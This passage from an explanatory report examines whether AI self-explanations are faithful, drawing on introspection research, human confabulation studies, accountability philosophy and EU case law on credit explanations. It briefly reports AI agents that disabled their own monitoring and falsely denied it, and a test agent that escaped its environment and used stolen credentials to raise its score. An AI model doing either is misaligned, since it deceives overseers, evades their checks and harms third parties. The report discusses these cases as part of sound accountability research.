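| Original random weights and those used in choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and those used in choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the models before they learned the strategies, and those used afterwards | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after training on correct reports, and those used in choices | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Models that had not yet learned the strategies could barely guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the accurate reports. The extra training also improved the models' reports about 100 new shoppers whose preferences the researchers had never taught them. For these shoppers, the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found for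 people in similar experiments is about 0.80.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights the model used, while 0.75 means about 56%. An applicant who asked only once could get a less accurate report than the average of ten reports.

The task was also easier than stating a real lending strategy. The prompt listed the five attributes and the models only had to supply numbers, so they never had to report relying on something nobody had thought to ask about, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The strategies had no thresholds or exceptions, and the models did not have to explain what the weights were meant to achieve.

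### Good decisions with bad reports

A model can learn to apply a strategy before it can report it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the shopper experiment on open models of the Qwen3 family. Early in the training of the largest model, with 32 billion weights, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended strategies, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately. Two of them tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on, and the researchers could not explain why.

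A bank therefore cannot infer from a model's good decisions that its explanations are good. Test results from one version also may not apply to another, since the early and late versions made similar choices but gave very different reports.

Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones. A report is grounded if the process it describes helped cause it. A model could describe its strategy correctly because it had separately learned a matching description. If the strategy changed, the description might stay the same.

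To look for grounding, they compared the parts of the network that mattered to the choices with the parts that mattered to the reports. They used 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The learned preferences also seemed to be in earlier layers of the accurate models, where the parts of the network that put things into words could perhaps use them.

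An auditor could in principle make this comparison without understanding the report. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so a low score is only weak evidence against a particular model. The researchers tested small additions to a model's weights, and only on simple strategies with five attributes.

### Inside knowledge or a good guess

People usually treat a decision-maker as an authority on its own reasons because they assume it knows something about them that outsiders cannot observe, which researchers call privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models have it, and they point out that learning to choose by certain weights may simply have made the models likely to state those weights.

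In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt, and found that each predicted its own responses better than another model could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model might do this by running its usual computation and reading off the result. It would then predict its answer without identifying the reasons for it.

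In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, using descriptions from other interpretability methods as the correct answers. On new features, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for an unrelated model of the same size and at most 74.1 for a Llama model almost nine times larger. But the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so part of the advantage may come from similar internals, which another model can also have.

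The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. The results might differ because these models had learned from each other's past behaviour, whereas the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' study had not learned from the past behaviour of the model they were explaining. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging how much randomness was used in their own answers than in other models' answers.

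A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and ask the model whether it detects a change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation. The model sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials with nothing added, production models never falsely reported a change.

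Singh and colleagues object that the model may have detected only that something was odd. They added trials in which they used an unusual prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its internals alone. Four open models often reported internal interference in these trials, even after the researchers had explained the difference. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used. They also argue that even reliable detection would not prove introspection, because a simple alarm triggered by a high number can report interference without representing anything about its own state.

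A forum may not need to settle whether a model has privileged access to how it makes decisions, because an applicant wants a true explanation, whatever its source. But if the model has no such access, its explanation deserves no more weight than one from an outside program that has analyzed the same decisions, and a regulator might prefer the outside program's.

Training can improve a model's self-reports without making them safe to rely on. Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to predict the effects of changing a prompt also got better at predicting them for quite different kinds of prompt. They also trained models to explain their behaviour freely. These explanations helped weak observers predict what the model would do, but misled strong observers with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

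### Reasons that change with the instructions

The company that runs a language model can influence the reasons the model gives. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed treating an AI system's stated reasons as the account of a "proxy actor", tested how training and instructions affect those reasons. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating drawn from online discussions and had another language model write self-interested opposites. They then trained versions of three open models on either the original rules or the opposites.

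The models decided what to do in 100 dilemmas, such as whether an assistant should reveal a secret to the user's partner. Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. These are the results for LLaMA-3.2-11B, based on 20 responses per row.

| Version and instructions | Main pattern in the stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Original model, no special instructions | 40% cited safety rules, 40% moral principles |
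| Trained on self-interested rules, no special instructions | 85% cited self-interest |
| Trained on self-interested rules, told to be honest and fair | 100% cited moral principles |
| Original model, given the opposite instructions | 85% cited self-interest |

The size of the effect varied. Without special instructions, the self-interested version of Qwen still cited moral principles about 70% of the time, and Pixtral often produced incoherent answers.

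Nguyen and colleagues recognise that the stated reasons may not be faithful. They argue that a forum judges the account it receives, and that the reasons can still help an auditor trace behaviour back to the training data. In their experiment, words typical of the self-interested rules did reappear in the models' reasons, which makes the reasons useful for investigating a model's training. But a refused applicant wants to know whether the stated reason produced the refusal, and a forum that cannot check this cannot tell whether the account is adequate.

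The researchers also warn that a consistent account of a bad decision is harder to challenge than a muddled one. In a larger test, the self-interested LLaMA both broke the reference norm and stated a rule that matched its action in 63.4% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the original model. If a bank instructed its model to mention fairness in every refusal, the reasons might be equally consistent, whatever had caused the refusals.

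### When a self-report is evidence

Suppose the bank's language model tells the applicant that it lends only if income exceeds debts by at least 25. An examiner can treat this self-report as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the model on cases where strategies A and B lead to different decisions, such as an income of 50 with debts of 40. The examiner uses the self-report to choose the cases and the model's decisions in those cases as evidence.

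Karvonen and colleagues have automated this kind of check. In one case, a model gave the wrong range of results for a function called "randomNum(max, min)" in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the names "max" and "min" caused the error, an investigating program replaced them with "a" and "b", and the error then occurred in one of 30 attempts. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, which is little compared with what is at stake in most loans.

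The bank could test a large sample of the model's reports before relying on those it has not checked individually. It would estimate the weights the model uses and compare them with the weights the model states, as Plunkett and colleagues did. A close match would be a reason to trust similar reports from the same model under the same instructions. The bank would have to repeat the test after retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

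The examiner should also ask for the reasoning recorded when the model made the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer. An explanation generated when the applicant complains may therefore be for a different decision from the one in dispute. It also cannot replace a log of what the system did, because it may be false. In October 2026, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" that one such agent had falsely denied disabling its monitoring.

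A factor's presence in a model's recorded reasoning is stronger evidence than its absence. If the model writes that an applicant's surname suggests a foreign background and treats this as a reason to refuse, a regulator has good grounds to investigate. But if the reasoning never mentions the surname, the hint experiments suggest that this is only weak evidence that the surname played no part. To find out, the examiner would have to change the surname and run the application again.

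Rerunning a model is less useful for checking its aims, because models with different aims can make identical decisions, like the two lenders that Selbst and Barocas describe. If the model's stated reason for refusing risky applicants is to protect the bank from losses, the examiner would need evidence beyond that statement, such as the bank's instructions, training records or a trace of the model's internals.

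## Is a machine harder to hold to account than a person?

A language model and a loan officer may both give false explanations of why a loan was refused. The bodies that hold people to account have long accepted their reasons without being able to inspect their thinking, so it is fair to ask why software should meet a higher standard.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

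In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tasks, the memorised words raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as the detergent Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

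Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the mental process behind it. They tested this by giving 152 readers a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with a description of a baby's messy crib removed from some copies. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the readers who saw it said it had increased the impact. Readers of the shorter version predicted almost the same effect, so the other group's reports about themselves were no better than an outsider's guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added two numbers by the schoolbook method may have a similar origin.

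These experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected mistakes, and they think people usually report a cause correctly if it is both noticeable and plausible, as a string of missed payments would be to a loan officer. The stocking experiment has a further weakness, because some shoppers would have picked the pair on the right wherever it was placed, and nobody can tell which ones. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on this experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

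In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%.

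Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally preferred, so some explanations still gave the real reason for the choice. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people missed at least half.

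The swaps show that people can fluently defend a choice they never made, but not that they invent their reasons for real choices. The stakes were also low. A loan officer with written criteria and a file in front of her has more to go on than someone comparing two faces. But confidence and detail are poor evidence that she is right about her reasons, and the same is true of a language model.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of software?

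*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque software hold it to a standard that people could not meet. A judge who explains a sentence names the considerations that mattered most and defends them briefly. Nobody asks what happened in her brain, and nobody can see how she came to give each consideration its weight. Biases she does not know about may have affected her. She may also decide which outcome is fair first and then search for a precedent to support it.

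Zerilli and colleagues describe the explanations people give one another using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she believed she had spent too much that week and wanted to save for a house. An account of her neurons would be longer and less useful. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should also be at this level, and that existing methods can supply them without examining the system's internal workings. An insurer could, for instance, tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

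They contrast this with a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords, which found it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee was willing to delay the use of neural networks for some purposes, and to let regulators require more transparent systems even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this would keep the most capable software out of medicine, law and finance, while people in those fields continued to give ordinary reasons for their decisions.

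The public seems to share the committee's instinct. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation and want stricter standards where more is at stake, but they argue that the standard should not depend on whether a person or a machine decides. They make an exception for software that becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little reason to use it otherwise.

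Hill restates the argument in two premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second. An objection like this seems right, because equal opacity could be a reason to worry about both. If two restaurants have equally dirty kitchens, an inspector is not mistaken to want one of them cleaner, especially if that one is easier to clean.

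Two other philosophers, Günther and Kasirzadeh, argue that software is often easier to inspect than a person. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, in which 189 people died. From the intentional stance, the plane's stability software believed the nose was too high and decided to push it down. That description is accurate but useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, which was faulty. Engineers can examine and change a design like this, which nobody can do with a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh also think people bear more responsibility for software than for another person's decisions, because people choose the software's design. They add that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy, which might be another reason to treat the two differently.

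Their second argument is that the intentional stance fails for some neural networks. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a formula such as *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅, where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. No everyday belief corresponds to it, and a simpler description in ordinary words might misrepresent it. They conclude that such networks can be explained only by their design.

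The first argument is stronger. An engineer can describe an aircraft's reliance on one sensor in a sentence, but the design of a trained network may amount to millions of weights, from which a forum can learn very little. The second argument also depends on how many networks cannot be described in ordinary terms. Researchers have since found features in language models that represent Texas and pre-eclampsia, though they cannot yet interpret most of what those models do.

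Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that the standard should be the same for machines and people, the insurer's explanation falls short of it. Mary's explanation includes what she wanted, but the insurer's leaves out the company's aim and its treatment of other customers, as does the bank's statement that an income of 45 would have secured the loan. A human underwriter who gave the insurer's answer would expect to be asked about both omissions.

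A person's stated reason can also be useful even if it does not accurately describe how they decided. A loan officer who says that she lends when income is at least twice the repayments gives her manager a rule to hold her to. If she refuses the next applicant who meets it, she must either explain the difference or admit a mistake. A language model that gives one applicant this reason may have no record of it when it decides the next application. The bank can make a similar commitment itself by recording the reason and checking later decisions against it.

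### Does expecting questions improve a decision?

People may decide differently if they know that somebody will ask them why. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves judgment only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they do not know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how the judgment was reached. People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

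An ordinary scoring network computes the same score from the same facts whether or not anyone will question the result, because the prospect of being questioned is not among its inputs. A bank could tell a language model in its instructions that an auditor will review every decision. That might change the model's answers, but the bank would have to test whether it improved them.

Training a model on people's or programs' ratings of its answers is a closer parallel to expecting to be judged. However, it resembles the situation where people know what their audience wants to hear, as with the model Anthropic trained to please reward models. If the raters preferred decisions with reassuring explanations, a lending model might learn to reassure people without making better decisions.

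The people who build and run the system can still do better work if they expect to be questioned. Lerner and Tetlock found that this expectation helps most when people know from the start that a well-informed person will ask for their reasons, as when an engineer knows that a regulator will ask why she chose the training data and the cut-off score. If the regulator asks only after the system is in use, the bank has a reason to defend choices it has already made.

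### Punishing a person and correcting a machine

A page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page has become popular in arguments about AI, although its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to a person who apparently first posted it online in 2017 and lost the original in a flood two years later. IBM's archivist searched for the page several times without success.

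In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley thinks the slogan is basically wrong. He takes people who repeat it to mean that nobody can socially punish a computer for a bad decision. He agrees, but considers social punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour or prevent harm. He describes computers as living in "a totalitarian surveillance state", where their owners can record everything they do, rewrite them when they misbehave, and replace them with something slightly faster. Developers regularly alter software that keeps giving wrong answers, while the equivalent for an employee would be brain surgery, which would be monstrous.

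One of Masley's examples is a self-driving Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of these drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo car is easy to identify, and the company loses money from even minor bad publicity, so it has a strong incentive to improve the software. In Florida, by contrast, a drunk driver who kills somebody can eventually get their licence back if they have no earlier conviction for drunk driving.

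If Masley reads the IBM slogan correctly, it uses "accountable" to mean able to suffer for a mistake, whereas Masley uses the word to mean that others can detect a decision-maker's mistakes and stop them from happening again. Neither meaning includes the duty to explain and justify a decision, which is central to Bovens's definition.

A reader's comment under Masley's article objects that a driver who has run over a cat can explain what happened, and although her memory may be partly a reconstruction, it is based on mental processes that did occur. The commenter expects an AI's account to be a plausible story with no connection to its actual computation. Experiments on people and on language models suggest that this contrast is too sharp, since people also invent reasons and models' explanations are sometimes accurate. But the objection does not depend on that contrast. Suppose a bank discovers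 that its network has been refusing too many self-employed people, and retrains it to behave better. The bank still hasn't answered to anybody for the earlier refusals. A self-employed person who was refused last year does not know whether being self-employed was the reason, and has had no chance to argue that the refusal was unfair.

The bank also decided what counted as a mistake. Owners have the powers Masley describes, but a refused applicant cannot read the logs or retrain the network. A correction can also fail if nobody knows why the system went wrong. If an image classifier mislabelled certain horses, engineers could train it on more pictures of horses, but if the new pictures carried the same copyright tag, it might keep relying on the tag.

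Masley is right that a forum can sometimes learn more from a machine than from a person. An examiner with a full record can reproduce a program's decision exactly, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues also noted, but no tribunal can rerun a loan officer's decision from last year with only the applicant's surname changed. Being able to rerun decisions may matter more for preventing repeated harm than whether the decision-maker can feel ashamed. In Masley's examples, though, Waymo or OpenAI suffers the bad publicity and changes its conduct. These examples show that companies can be accountable for their machines, which is compatible with the IBM slogan.

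Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that a machine's immunity to punishment matters. In their view, people need the threat of fines and dismissal because their motives can lead them astray, while machines cannot be tempted to behave badly. That assumption looks less safe now that developers train AI agents to pursue goals. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a cybersecurity agent that its developers were testing with some safeguards deliberately switched off. To try to raise its test score, the agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. The episode lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions. A machine can evidently have something like a bad incentive, and its owner may not be watching closely enough to correct it in time.

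### Four ways for people to avoid answering

If the software cannot answer for a decision, some person or organisation must. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding them accountable when computers take over work from people. She and her co-authors updated the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

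| Barrier | The basic excuse | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Too many people worked on the system for anyone to say who caused the harm | Firms adapt ready-made models whose developers did not have that use in mind |
| "Bugs" | All software has faults | Some wrong predictions are normal for any statistical model |
| The computer as scapegoat | The computer did it | Developers can point to an expected error rate or to randomness in training |
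| Ownership without liability | We own the software, but our terms of service exclude responsibility for damage | Vendors cite trade secrets to refuse an audit, or say that the user misused the system |

The excuses can support one another. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say that some errors are inevitable. If the patient does not accept this, the developers can say that the system is performing as specified. In both replies they treat the 6% error rate as unavoidable, although people decided that 94% was good enough and that doctors should use the system.

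Cooper and colleagues compare blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps to cause the death but intends nothing. They also dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from the people who build and use algorithms.

The barriers are not permanent. Many researchers treated discriminatory predictions as a problem for them to fix, rather than dismissing them as an unavoidable result of biased records, and developed training methods to reduce them. These methods make it harder for a bank to call the problem inevitable.

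### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible for what a machine does if it keeps learning. People are usually considered responsible for something only if they had some control over it and could have known what would happen. The machine's makers and users may meet neither condition. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

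Hilbert replies that every machine-learning system starts with a goal that a person has chosen. Other people then choose its training data, decide where to use it, give it instructions, and monitor the results or fail to monitor them. He would trace these choices and assign each person a share of responsibility according to how specific their intention was and how far they could have foreseen the harm. One of his examples is a health-care program that gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick White patients because its designers had built it to predict how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Anyone can understand what was wrong with that choice without examining the program's inner workings.

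This narrows the gap but does not close it. Somebody at the bank chose to predict defaults, but may have had no way of knowing that the network would learn to penalise a recent house move. Matthias's argument concerns that kind of surprise. A bank that puts an unpredictable system in charge of loans might still be at fault for taking the risk, especially if it did not test the system first. Hilbert himself lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the problems that current law leaves unsolved.

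It helps to ask separately who is to blame for a harm and who must compensate the victim. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026) argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. Suppose the bank's network wrongly refuses a loan, so the applicant cannot complete a house purchase. To blame an engineer, a forum would want to know what she knew about the network's faults and whether a careful person would have noticed them. To decide who should pay, it might need to know only that the bank's system made the error and that the applicant lost money because of it.

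Strict liability can make that second question easier still, because it requires a party to compensate victims even if nobody proves that it did anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for a range of harms to which many people contribute, and would place the duty on whoever is best placed to prevent them. The bank or its vendor, rather than the applicant, would then bear the cost of accidental harm and have a reason to take more care. The applicant could receive the money without ever learning why the network refused the loan.

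### When the system seems to answer for itself

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn that explanations may make it harder for people to trace responsibility to a system's makers, although they are supposed to help. People blame someone partly for the reasons behind what they did, so a system whose decisions come with reasons may look like a proper target for blame. It may also appear to act on purpose, or to be capable enough to have avoided the harm. Experiments have already found that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges.

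People may also blame the applicant, as Selbst and Barocas warned about advice on how to get a better result. Lima and colleagues add that explanations offering such advice give people a false sense of control over the system. A company could exploit both effects by presenting the algorithm as the decision-maker and the applicant as the person able to change the result.

Lima and colleagues base this argument on general research into how people assign blame. They do not report an experiment showing that a system attracts more blame once it explains itself. Still, their worry seems more pressing when a language model generates the message "I refused your loan because your debts are too high" than when the applicant receives a printed list of factors. The bank could reduce the risk by writing "we refused your loan" and naming a person who will answer questions. Lima and colleagues recommend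 that explanations avoid presenting the algorithm as an agent. They also prefer models that people can understand directly, partly because these keep attention on the designers' choices. Finally, they want binding regulation so that designers cannot escape responsibility.

*Can we blame a chatbot if it goes wrong?* (Kang, 2024) recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a Canadian tribunal in 2024. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him to buy a full-price ticket and claim the difference afterwards. He did so, but the airline refused to refund him because its policy did not allow it. When he took the airline to the tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was a legal entity separate from the company.

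The tribunal ruled for the customer. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told people, just as it was for the rest of the site. Its reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked or why it had got the policy wrong. The case was also simple because the customer had dealt only with the airline. Kang lists other parties who might share responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes, including its developer and the supplier of its training data. If Air Canada wanted one of them to bear the cost, it might have to find out what had gone wrong inside the chatbot.

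## What explanation does the law give the person affected?

A court can order compensation without learning why a program made a mistake, as the Air Canada case showed. Some laws also entitle the person affected to an explanation, and a company can break these laws by withholding one even if its decision was sound. Much of this law concerns credit, so someone refused a loan is a good test case.

### The GDPR and the dispute over its wording

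The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

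That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. However, Article 15 entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked. Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law and do not create rights by themselves.

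Scholars began arguing about these passages before the regulation applied. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs related to its predictions, so that people could tell, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for members of a minority.

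Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. They argued that Article 15 also covers only how a system works in general, because it uses the same words, and they called this a right to be informed.

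Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that a right to meaningful information about a decision's logic is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information had to be good enough for people to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be neatly separated from explaining its decision in a particular case. If a program always gives the same answer to the same inputs, someone who understands its general logic and knows their own data can work out why it refused them.

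Wachter and her co-authors conceded that the person affected has a right to general information, which is close to what the loan applicant in this dispute would call the bank's strategy. They denied that the person has a right to the reasons for a particular refusal.

### Who made the decision?

A credit agency can avoid the question of what explanation it owes if it does not count as having made a decision. In one case, a bank refused a woman a loan on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the facts it used and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

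In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because it had made no decision, and the lender would probably not know how the agency had produced the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency, which has the model. It does not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score, especially if an employee also looks at other documents.

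### A contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the EU gave the right to an explanation its fullest treatment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Neither helped her understand why she had failed the check.

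The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information.

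The Viennese court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which reasoned mainly from the right's purpose. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The judges therefore found in Article 15 a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, and cited Recital 71 in support. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

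The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that answered a complaint by providing its network's weights would therefore fail to meet this requirement. The judges added that the complexity of the processing does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

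Because of the word "actually", the explanation has to be faithful, in this report's terms. If the "equal weighting" did not produce the assessment that the phone company used in CK's case, the agency must explain how it arrived at that assessment and why the assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

The judges also suggested that, for profiling like this, the Viennese court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the judges did not require this form or say that it would always be enough.

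Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can therefore examine a formula that would have been useless to CK as an explanation, and compare it with what the agency told her.

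*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, calls this a first step, since consumers still cannot obtain such protected information directly. Their access depends on an official having the time and expertise to examine it.

### Must the lender explain its strategy?

"Procedure and principles" sounds like a description of a strategy, whereas a statement of how different data would have changed the result describes a single case. The same statement can be true under different strategies. The earlier lending strategies were A (income at least 25 above debts), B (income of at least 45) and C (A for people with debts below 30, B for everyone else). All three refuse the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20, and all three would accept that applicant if the income were 45.

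| Strategy | Data used | Income that would have secured the loan | Debts that would have secured the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income and debts | 45 | 15 |
| B | Income | 45 | None |
| C | Income and debts | 45 | 15 |

The judgment requires an explanation that at least lets people understand which of their data the system used. Knowing this would be enough to tell A from B. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which has no legal force, describes a broader duty that also covers how the system used the data.

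But the applicant would get the same answers under A and C. Under C, the bank lends to someone with an income of 50 and debts of 40, whose margin is 10, while refusing the applicant, whose margin is 20. This would give the applicant a strong ground for contesting the refusal. If the purpose of the explanation is to make a challenge possible, the bank ought to disclose the switch at 30. A national court might not require this if it considered the suggestion about varied data sufficient.

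The law is better read as requiring the lender to disclose the part of its strategy that it applied to this person, in enough detail to allow a challenge. The lender probably does not have to justify that strategy. The official guidelines that the judges cited refer to the rationale behind the decision "or" the criteria relied on, so a lender might comply by stating its criteria without explaining why it chose them.

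### What a bank with a neural network would have to produce

Even listing the data takes some work, because a letter naming every fact the network received would not be concise. The bank would have to rerun the application with one fact changed, and then with several changed together, to find out which facts made a noticeable difference. It could then write something like, "We used mainly your income and debts. A larger gap between them raises your score. We would have approved the loan if your income had been 45, or if your debts had been 15."

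Before sending the letter, the bank should test the middle sentence on other applications, because it is a claim about the network's general behaviour. If the network follows C, the claim fails for people with debts of 30 or more. The bank should also keep the applicant's data, the score and the exact version of the network, so that a regulator can repeat the tests. Without these records, it may be impossible a year later to establish what the bank "actually applied".

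A list of SHAP contributions would be a weak substitute, because the numbers depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. A language model's own account of its reasons would be even weaker unless the bank had tested it. The judgment does not prescribe a technique or set a permitted error rate for a simplified description.

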